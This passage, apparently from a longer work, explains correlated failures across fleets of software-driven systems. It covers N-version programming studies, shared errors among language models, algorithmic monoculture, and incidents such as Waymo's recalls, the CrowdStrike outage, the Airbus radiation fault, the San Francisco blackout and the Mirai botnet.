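Running several different programs can protect a fleet from common-cause failures, but only to the extent that the programs fail independently. Engineers have tried to get this protection within single systems through *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. If three versions each fail independently on a fraction p of inputs, at least two fail together on about 3p² of inputs. With p = 0.0007, that is about 1.5 inputs in a million, nearly 500 times fewer than for one program.

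Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities each wrote a program, 27 in all, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million simulated inputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that six programs never failed, that the average failure rate was 0.0007 and that the worst was 0.009. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than independence predicts, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Groups of three programs that decided by vote failed on about 0.00004 of inputs. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer, far short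 of the roughly 500 times that independence would predict.

The critics, led by Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist and prominent advocate of the method, objected that the students had worked too casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics. It too rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is a strong answer because that study used a development method close to the one the critics recommended.

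Some of the joint failures came from different mistakes in completely unrelated parts of the programs' code. A likely explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer to handle correctly. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two given programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

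AI has made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which write and test software from instructions in ordinary language. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced programs that passed the same kind of 200-case screening. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The researchers traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

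Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful in practice. But the remaining third of the groups must have failed about 416 times each on average. A group can fail only when at least two of its programs are wrong on the same input, and there were only 429 such inputs in the whole experiment, so most of the failing groups must have failed on nearly the same inputs. In these tests, voting gave practically no protection when two programs in a group shared a weakness.

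Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in a broader experiment, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Combining five solutions by vote raised the average share of fully correct programs from 88% to 91%. This was only 44% of the improvement expected if the solutions had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the solutions came from the same model. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. The problems were short and contest-style, with precise specifications, and the ambiguities of a larger project could make shared mistakes more common.

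Later updates can also change the correlation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, retrained a neural network that sorted computer-network sessions into harmless ones and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test sessions, it now got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. They point out that the same could happen in a car that measures distance with both a camera and a laser scanner. If the camera's software had worked in situations where the scanner failed, retraining could make both fail at once, even though the camera had improved on average. They did not observe this in a vehicle, but their results give no reason to rule it out.

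Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low, as it is for the most critical systems. An engineer would have to show that joint failures are even rarer than single ones, so the shortage of test miles described earlier would be even worse.

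### Shared mistakes in language models

Language models allow a much larger comparison, because hundreds of them have answered the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models' answers to another 14,042. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Pairs in the group of 71 did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group the figures were 42% and about 13%.

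Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities, so better models may make more similar mistakes. The percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They don't include how often both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge this kind of finding in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, although Garg also worked on the earlier study. They point out that two models can both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones without having anything else in common. When they reanalysed the same two sets of answers and adjusted for each question's difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

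Their method infers how hard a question is from the models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this weakness themselves. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed barely correlated, but the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

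The dispute matters less to the harm a fleet can do than it may seem, because ten systems that all fail on a hard case still fail together. If they fail because the case is hard, buying one of the systems from a different company may not help. The dispute does matter to somebody who wants to know whether AI companies are copying one another or training on the same data.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents running on the same model. At that correlation, ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, which is the number of agents divided by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, the term in square brackets in the variance formula. A simulated market of ten agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than a single agent, which answered 70.2% correctly.

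*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These figures probably exaggerate the similarity. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and both models in a pair face the same outcome. The errors of two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have a correlation of 1, even if the forecasters shared no insight or bias. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in their training data.

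### Why everyone may choose the same program

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) explain why companies may use shared software despite its risks. The term *algorithmic monoculture* compares many organisations' reliance on one algorithm to a region that grows a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a monoculture can leave everybody worse off even without a shock, though people usually see it as a trade-off between better results in normal times and worse results after a shock.

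In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it.

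The reason is that independent second opinions are valuable. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice and inherits any mistake in the ranking. If it used its own evaluator, it would often have a different first choice, who is better on average than the second choice on the shared list. It also benefits when its competitor is less accurate, because the competitor is then more likely to leave the best candidate available.

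This result applies only to algorithms within a certain range of accuracy, since a perfect one would find the two best candidates. It also depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it does not show that two taxi companies would have more accidents if they bought the same driving software. But the incentive is probably similar, because each company has good reason to choose the program with the best average record, and no single company's average shows the correlation this creates. If they all choose the same program, they all have the same faults, which in hiring can mean that the same applicants are rejected every time.

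### When failures spread

A common cause can only make units fail if they meet the trigger, but with contagion, a unit that meets the trigger can pass the failure on to others that never met it. How far the failure spreads depends mainly on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is two at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the failure can spread through much of the fleet unless somebody breaks the connection or few units are left to affect.

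Connections between units therefore create risk even when the units run different software, as in the flash crash. Contagion and common causes can also reinforce each other. The 2003 blackout spread along a chain, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that backup systems had failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were too similar. When copies of one program can communicate, it may be hard to tell whether they influenced one another or would all have done the same thing separately.

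## Software faults in deployed fleets

The harm caused by a shared fault depends largely on what triggers it. The trigger may be a situation on the road, such as roadworks, that a car's software handles badly, a physical disturbance that corrupts data inside a computer, a faulty update sent out by an operator, or the loss of a central service that all the machines need. Roadworks affect only the cars that drive into them, but an update can reach millions of computers in little more than an hour.

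### Flooded roads and closed lanes

The Waymo car that drove into the San Antonio flood detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at a lower speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better sensors might not have helped, because the fault seems to lie in planning (the software that decides what the car should do) rather than perception (the software that identifies what is around it).

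The filing describes no other such incident. That day, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather, which kept the cars away from the fault's trigger but left the fault in every car. Such restrictions lower the failure rate quickly, but only to the extent that Waymo can predict which high-speed roads will flood.

The next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 cars that could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards,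 failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

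Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days, which is far more clustering than chance would produce. The filing doesn't explain the clusters, but roadworks stay in place for hours, and every car that takes the same route meets the same signs and cones. A local trigger like this can affect one car after another until somebody notices, though it can't affect the whole fleet.

Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions an earlier recall over errors in predicting the movement of a towed vehicle. According to Waymo, two of its cars had hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other in December 2023. Two human drivers might have made the same mistake, but the second Waymo car was likely to repeat the first car's mistake because it was running the same software.

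Waymo began sending out new software for the construction-zone fault on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Yet between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo made a change on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

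California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving across the country. The resulting recall covered 4,488 cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. Waymo said the incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

These accounts don't show whether the same code caused the autumn and spring incidents. Lanes can be closed with many arrangements of signs, cones, barriers and police cars, so software that handles the arrangements engineers have studied may still fail on others. Waymo sends the same software to every car, so a repair reaches the whole fleet, along with any gaps in it.

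### What a software recall means

A software recall is usually a remote update, so the cars don't have to go back to a garage. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy, and the legal term "recall" applies whether the defect is a cracked axle or a mistake in code.

The company has often finished the update before the public hears of the recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 cars and dates from February, but Waymo had replaced the software the previous December. The gap was six months for 1,212 cars in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). In November 2026, Waymo filed the closed-lane recall and, on the same day, another over how its cars respond to police directing traffic. It had completed the update for the police recall 13 days earlier. Waymo filed the flood recall,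 however, before the final remedy was ready.

Each of Waymo's filings also gives an "estimated percentage with defect", which was 100% for both the flood and the construction-zone recalls. Every recalled car therefore had the fault, but at most 13 of the 3,871 cars in the June recall, or about 0.3%, were involved in the incidents that the filing describes.

Mechanical faults often affect a smaller percentage of units because only some of the parts are badly made or worn, as with the South African army's guns. Robotaxi recalls tend to cover the whole fleet, as Waymo's did and as one by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did in July 2026. The number of cars recalled is a measure of how many share a fault, but it reveals very little about how dangerous the fault is. Waymo's recalls grew from 444 cars in February 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026, mostly because its fleet had grown about tenfold.

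### A physical disturbance inside the computer

Correct information about the outside world can also be corrupted after a computer receives it. Memory chips store data as electrical charges, and a fast-moving particle from space can change one of them, turning a 0 into a 1. Aircraft are more exposed than cars because they have less atmosphere above them to absorb the radiation. Engineers expect such errors and design flight computers to detect or correct them, so an error usually becomes dangerous only if this protection has a fault.

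On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Investigators focused on a computer called the ELAC, which controls the elevators and ailerons, the movable surfaces that tilt an aircraft up, down and sideways. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt critical flight-control data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to fix the affected computers before flying passengers on those aircraft again.

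Airbus said around 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the A320-family aircraft in service. Technicians could fix most of them by reinstalling the previous version of the software. This suggests that the older version handled the corrupted data correctly and that the newer one introduced a fault that radiation triggered.

A failure rate that matters across a whole fleet could be almost impossible for a single airline to detect, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. The manufacturer and the regulator were much better placed to see the problem because they received reports from the whole fleet.

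How correlated the failures would be depends on the source of the particles. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive constantly and would affect aircraft one by one. A strong solar storm can raise radiation over a large part of the world for several hours, which would increase the chance of failure in many aircraft at once. Even then, a particle would have to hit a vulnerable part of a particular chip, so most aircraft would probably be unaffected. The failures would be correlated in the way that crashes among human drivers are on an icy day, which is much weaker than the correlation when thousands of cars follow one route into a fire.

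Airbus and the airlines corrected the fault quickly once they had identified it. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 of the aircraft still needed work. A technician had to install the software on board each aircraft, but this usually took only a few hours. The sudden demand for repairs still disrupted flights on one of the busiest US travel weekends of the year. The Colombian airline Avianca said the recall affected more than 70% of its fleet, and it stopped selling tickets for travel before 8 December. Precautions against a shared fault can therefore take many units out of service at once, even when the fault itself causes failures one at a time.

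### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024, an update from the US security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs on customers' computers, where it monitors for signs of an attack, decides what looks dangerous and acts without waiting for a person. It therefore fits the wider definition of a robot that Lin and colleagues used in 2011, even though it has no body.

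Falcon consists of a main program, called the sensor, and files of detection rules. CrowdStrike can respond to new attacks by sending out new rule files without replacing the sensor. The company's root-cause analysis, published in August 2024, traces the failure through the following steps.

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could detect attacks using named pipes, a means by which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this feature listed 21 inputs, but the code that supplied them provided only 20.
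2. CrowdStrike's tests did not reveal the mismatch. The test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never needed to look for it.
3. In March and April, CrowdStrike sent customers four sets of rules that used the feature. These rules also accepted any value for the 21st input, and they worked normally.
4. On 19 July, CrowdStrike prepared two more sets, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. A checking program approved them because it assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 inputs.
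5. When a computer received the new rules, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It had no check to stop it reading past the end of the list, so it read an unrelated part of the computer's memory.
6. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there can bring down the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program. Windows crashed, and many of the computers crashed again each time they restarted.

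The fault had therefore been in the sensor since February, and the July rules triggered it. CrowdStrike could have prevented the crashes in several ways, such as by comparing the two numbers when it built the sensor, testing with a specific value for the 21st input, or limiting how far the sensor could read. It also sent the new rules to all its customers' online computers at once. A staged rollout would have confined the first crashes to a small group.

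The months of trouble-free use before July were almost no evidence of safety, because no rule tested in that time had needed the 21st input. If all 8.5 million computers had run the feature from 5 March to 19 July, they would have accumulated more than a billion days of use without this failure. The rule of three would have put the failure rate below about one in 385 million computer-days, but that estimate would not have applied once a rule needed the 21st input.

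CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off during that time were unaffected, but many that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to receive the corrected version. Although the faulty file had been sent out automatically, staff had to start these computers in a recovery mode and delete it one computer at a time, often in person. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were running again by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

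Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected less than 1% of all Windows computers. The harm was disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran essential services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, which insures businesses against computer outages, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The crash was a common-cause failure because the same update affected each computer directly, without spreading from one to another. Some of the later disruption did spread, as when a missing aircraft or crew delayed the next flight.

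An update can also introduce a fault without triggering it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns cars that could illegally pass stopped school buses. It covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests that the August release introduced the fault. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop sign. The whole fleet may have received the fault through one release, but each car could fail only when it met a school bus. CrowdStrike's update was far more destructive because ordinary activity on any Windows computer made the sensor use the new rules.

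Testing every update well does not remove the common-cause problem, because an attacker who controls the update system can send out a malicious update. But remote updates are also the main reason Waymo could change thousands of cars in two weeks.

### Loss of a central service

Machines can also fail together without a software change or unusual surroundings. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stalled in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The police blamed a "system failure". The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars stopped. The police said that nobody was injured, but local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to get out into heavy traffic.

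A Chinese column marking 100 days since the outage, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number of affected cars at 80 to 100 and reports several rear-end collisions. It attributes the outage to the cars losing contact with the company's cloud platform, the remote computers that the service depends on. This reportedly triggered a "minimum-risk" routine that made each car stop where it was.

This explanation is plausible but not established. One passenger's car displayed a driving-system fault message, and a customer-service worker attributed the problem to a network failure. But 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that by 5 September, Apollo Go had not disclosed the specific cause.

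The scale of the outage is uncertain too. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that the Wuhan fleet has more than 1,000 driverless cars, so if the estimate of 100 stopped cars is right, about a tenth or less of the fleet seems to have stopped. Perhaps many of the other cars were parked, or the failure affected only some of the connections. The estimate might also include only cars that blocked traffic. The reports are compatible with any of these explanations, which have different implications for how widely a similar failure could spread.

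If the cloud explanation is right, each car may have stopped as intended. Stopping may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but a hundred stopped cars can block ring roads and create hazards for everyone behind them. Waymo's cars also obstructed traffic during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. Designers therefore need to consider how many cars may stop at once, as well as whether stopping is safe for one car.

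The passengers also needed help at the same time. The passenger who described the message on the screen waited ten minutes for staff who were supposed to arrive in five, then used an emergency button to reach customer service. Others reportedly got no effective help from the buttons or screens in their cars and had to rely on the police. A support team that can deal with a few stranded cars may not have enough people for a hundred, particularly if the cars are blocking the roads the team needs to use.

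Making a central service more reliable reduces the number of outages, but each outage can still affect every car that depends on the service at once. If 1,000 cars depend on a service that works 99.99% of the time, all 1,000 may stop together for about 53 minutes a year. If each car had its own equally reliable service that failed independently, each would still lose about 53 minutes a year, but very few cars would be stopped at the same moment.

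Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. Cars began to return in August, but mainly in outlying districts, and some customers there still could not get a ride. A draft Chinese safety standard from June would require driving systems to cope on their own when communications become unstable or remote assistance fails. This would make the loss of a central service less likely to cause every car to fail, though it would not prevent the loss itself.

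### How much time there is to intervene

The harm also depends on whether anyone can act between the first failure and the rest. Waymo had eight days between the first construction-zone incident in its filing and the next five, but it began reviewing them only after all six had happened. After CrowdStrike released its update, the people who saw the first crashes had almost no time to protect anyone else, so the safest time to intervene was before the release.

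| Trigger | Main case | How quickly failures can accumulate | Chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation that the software handles badly | Waymo cars on flooded roads and in roadworks | One car at a time, or several in a day at the same hazard | Often good after the first failure, if the operator recognises the pattern and can keep other cars away |
| Physical disturbance | Corrupted flight-control data in the Airbus A320 | Usually one aircraft at a time, with a higher risk for many during a solar storm | Good if the manufacturer identifies the fault early, but correction may ground many aircraft together |
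| Faulty update | CrowdStrike's detection rules | Millions of computers in little more than an hour | Good before release, poor once the update has reached every unit |
| Loss of a central service | Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan, if the reported cause is correct | Many connected cars within minutes | Poor during the outage unless the cars can continue or reach a safe place without the service |

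## Default settings and fallback behaviour

The Baidu cars that stopped in Wuhan may have been following a *default*, the setting or behaviour a unit has unless somebody changes it. A default can be as simple as a factory password or as complicated as the rules for emergency braking. Somebody at the manufacturer chooses it once, and every unit then follows it, often in conditions that person never considered.

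A default setting can cause harm even when the software works exactly as intended, whereas CrowdStrike's update crashed computers because the software did something nobody at the company wanted. Engineers won't find a harmful default by checking the software against its specification. They have to ask whether the specification was a good choice, and people may reasonably disagree about that. The line between bugs and harmful defaults isn't sharp, because a bad enough choice is also a design defect, and regulators can treat it as one.

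### Rolling through stop signs

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that it had deliberately programmed to roll through some stop signs. The cars had a test version of Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance software that needs human supervision. According to the recall report quoted in The Brake Report's *Ignoring stop signs causes self driving Tesla recall*, a car could travel through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph under certain conditions, including that the software had detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

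NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, the same share as in Waymo's flood recall. Unlike Waymo's defect, Tesla's was an intended feature. CarExpert's *US authority issues recall for Teslas rolling stop feature* reports that Tesla had promoted rolling stops as part of a driving mode called Assertive, in which the car also followed other vehicles more closely and changed lanes more often.

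Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, but each makes that choice for one car on one occasion. If every recalled Tesla had reached two junctions a day where it was set to do the same, the company's choice would have produced more than 100,000 rolling stops daily. Tesla decided what each driving mode did, though drivers had some control if they could choose a milder one.

Tesla introduced the rolling-stop feature in software version 2020.40.4.10, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, and planned to disable it by remote update from early February 2022. If the version number reflects its date, some cars had by then been able to roll through stop signs for more than a year. The cars reached stop signs separately, so any harm would have occurred one junction at a time. Fallback behaviour can be more disruptive because one event can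 activate it in hundreds of cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant can signal the safest action but doesn't take control of the car.

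This fallback is sensible for a single car at a dark junction. It usually causes only a short wait and could keep the car from pulling out at the wrong moment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, the assistants took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

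Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, later told the city's supervisors that the scale of the blackout and the cars' cautious approach to dark traffic signals had together caused the problem, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun set a few minutes before 5 p.m. that day, so fading light may also have made the junctions harder to judge, although Waymo doesn't mention this in its account.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car, though some reports described them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of cars there. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour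 caused some of the stops. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully that day.

The stopped cars delayed emergency crews and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo car was blocking traffic when firefighters reached the burning substation, and they had to spend time moving it. Another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a third blocked a fire crew on the way to a different fire. In seven incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

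Emergency dispatchers were already taking about 40% more calls than on an average day. They also called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. The power cut increased the demand for ambulances and fire engines while leaving cars in their way. A stalled car probably did more harm that evening than it would have on a normal day, so harm can grow faster than the number of failures.

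The blackout would have caused serious congestion even without robotaxis, and the city's rail services also had to cut back. SFMTA concedes that it can't neatly separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage, but it also thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to record them. The strongest evidence is the city's dispatch records, which give the times and places of delays to emergency crews.

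### Why the requests piled up

A support team can quickly fall behind when requests surge. Suppose 20 operators each clear two requests a minute, or 40 between them, so they keep up when 30 arrive each minute. If a power cut raises the rate to 400, the backlog grows by 360 a minute and reaches 3,600 after ten minutes. Even if the rate then drops back to 30, the operators can reduce the backlog by only ten requests a minute, so clearing it takes six hours.

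In practice, a car that is already waiting may not send another request. This limits the backlog, but it can leave most of the fleet standing still. Suppose 800 cars each need an answer after every two minutes of driving. At first they send 400 requests a minute, but the operators can release only 40 cars a minute. Each released car drives for two minutes before it stops again, so only about 80 cars are moving at a time. The other 720 wait about 18 minutes for each answer. With 40 operators, about 160 cars would be moving, and keeping the whole fleet moving would take 200.

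These numbers are only an illustration, but Waymo did have only about 70 remote operators for roughly 3,000 cars nationwide in March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). One operator for every 43 cars may be plenty when cars need help at different times. Jain told the supervisors that the company studies demand and can add assistance to match it. That works for predictable peaks, but in a sudden blackout every car in the area has the same reason to request help.

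In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning queued requests could make delays grow even faster than a shortage of staff would. He also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An operator might need to free the car at the front first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. Smith questions whether stopping in a traffic lane should count as an acceptable fallback. He wants the industry's standard to set a minimum level of safety for the minimal risk condition, so that a company could not comply by leaving a car in the middle of a junction.

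After the blackout, Waymo tried to reduce requests and respond to surges sooner. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more information and reduces the need for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert to staff. In the example of 800 cars, cutting requests from one every two minutes of driving to one every 20 would help as much as hiring 180 more operators.

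The new default has its own risk, because cars that cross dark junctions more decisively will have fewer of their decisions checked. If skipping the check caused one collision in every 10,000 crossings, the chance of at least one collision over 7,000 crossings would be about 50%. Choosing between the two defaults requires an estimate of that rate, and Waymo gives none in either of its accounts.

Cars that are prepared for dark traffic lights can still stop together for other reasons. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, this time because they ran out of charge.

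The city wants the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address. The city has the better case, because Waymo itself says that checks from its early deployment no longer matched its scale, so a fallback can become unsafe simply because the company adds more cars.

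### Factory passwords

A default can also make many machines easy to take over. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai infected home routers, internet-connected cameras and video recorders by logging in with their factory usernames and passwords. Each infected device searched the internet for others that accepted remote logins and tried about 60 common combinations. When one worked, the attackers' system installed Mirai on the new device, which began its own search. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) put the peak at about 600,000 infected devices.

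The attackers used the infected devices to flood chosen targets with internet traffic. On 21 October 2016, they hit Dyn, a company that helped web browsers find the addresses of websites, and many people in the United States could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other major sites for hours. A camera with a weak password was a minor risk to most owners, who may never have noticed the infection. The harm to other people was large because so many devices had passwords from the same short list.

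Mirai spread from device to device, and it spread so far because many devices shared the same default passwords. Many owners had never changed the password, and some devices gave them no practical way to do so. Telling people to choose a better password would therefore have protected only some of the devices.

Later laws put the duty on manufacturers instead. Since 2020, California has required many connected devices to have either a password unique to each device or a step that makes the user set a new one before first use. The United Kingdom has banned shared default passwords on most consumer connected products since April 2024, and the ban also covers passwords based on a simple counter. If each device has its own password, an attacker who learns one can use it on only that device. The laws don't change the passwords on older devices still in use, but they make passwords differ across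 new devices without relying on owners to take the initiative.

### Braking and dodging

Manufacturers can't make every default different, and a car needs some rule for emergencies. In his 2016 paper, Lin questions the seemingly obvious rule, which is to brake. Hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with another vehicle close behind, and steering around a small object or driving over it may be safer. Handing control to a human doesn't solve the problem either, because a driver who has been reading or napping may need up to 40 seconds to understand the situation, while a typical accident allows one or two.

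Lin considers the reply that braking would still prevent most accidents, even if it made a few worse. He is wary of deciding by numbers alone, since somebody also has to judge how much each kind of harm matters. Preventing most accidents is still a good reason to brake when the car knows little about its surroundings, but it is a weaker one once the sensors can detect a truck close behind or an empty lane alongside, because the designers can then write a more specific rule.

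A rule that seems obviously right can also fail in unusual circumstances. In one of Lin's thought experiments, a driverless car waits at a junction while children cross in front of it. It detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind, which would damage the car and perhaps give its passenger whiplash. As programmed, the car turns right to avoid the collision. The truck continues through the junction, killing two of the children and seriously injuring others.

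A human driver might have done the same in a panic. Lin thinks it is harder to forgive in a programmer, who could have considered the case a year or more ahead. When every car follows the rule, the programmer can also expect the case to happen. Suppose a large fleet avoids 10,000 rear-end collisions a year this way, and people are crossing in front of the car in one of every 1,000 cases. The rule prevents thousands of minor injuries but exposes pedestrians to a vehicle ten times a year.

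The obvious fix is an exception that keeps the car in place when somebody is in front of it. That may well be the best rule, but it works only if someone thought to include it and the car detects the people. A row of identical cars creates another problem. If a truck approaches three of them at a junction and each has room to pull aside, the last car moves and exposes the second, which moves and exposes the first. The truck may then reach the people on the crossing. Each car has avoided a minor collision, but any one of them might have stopped the truck by staying in place.

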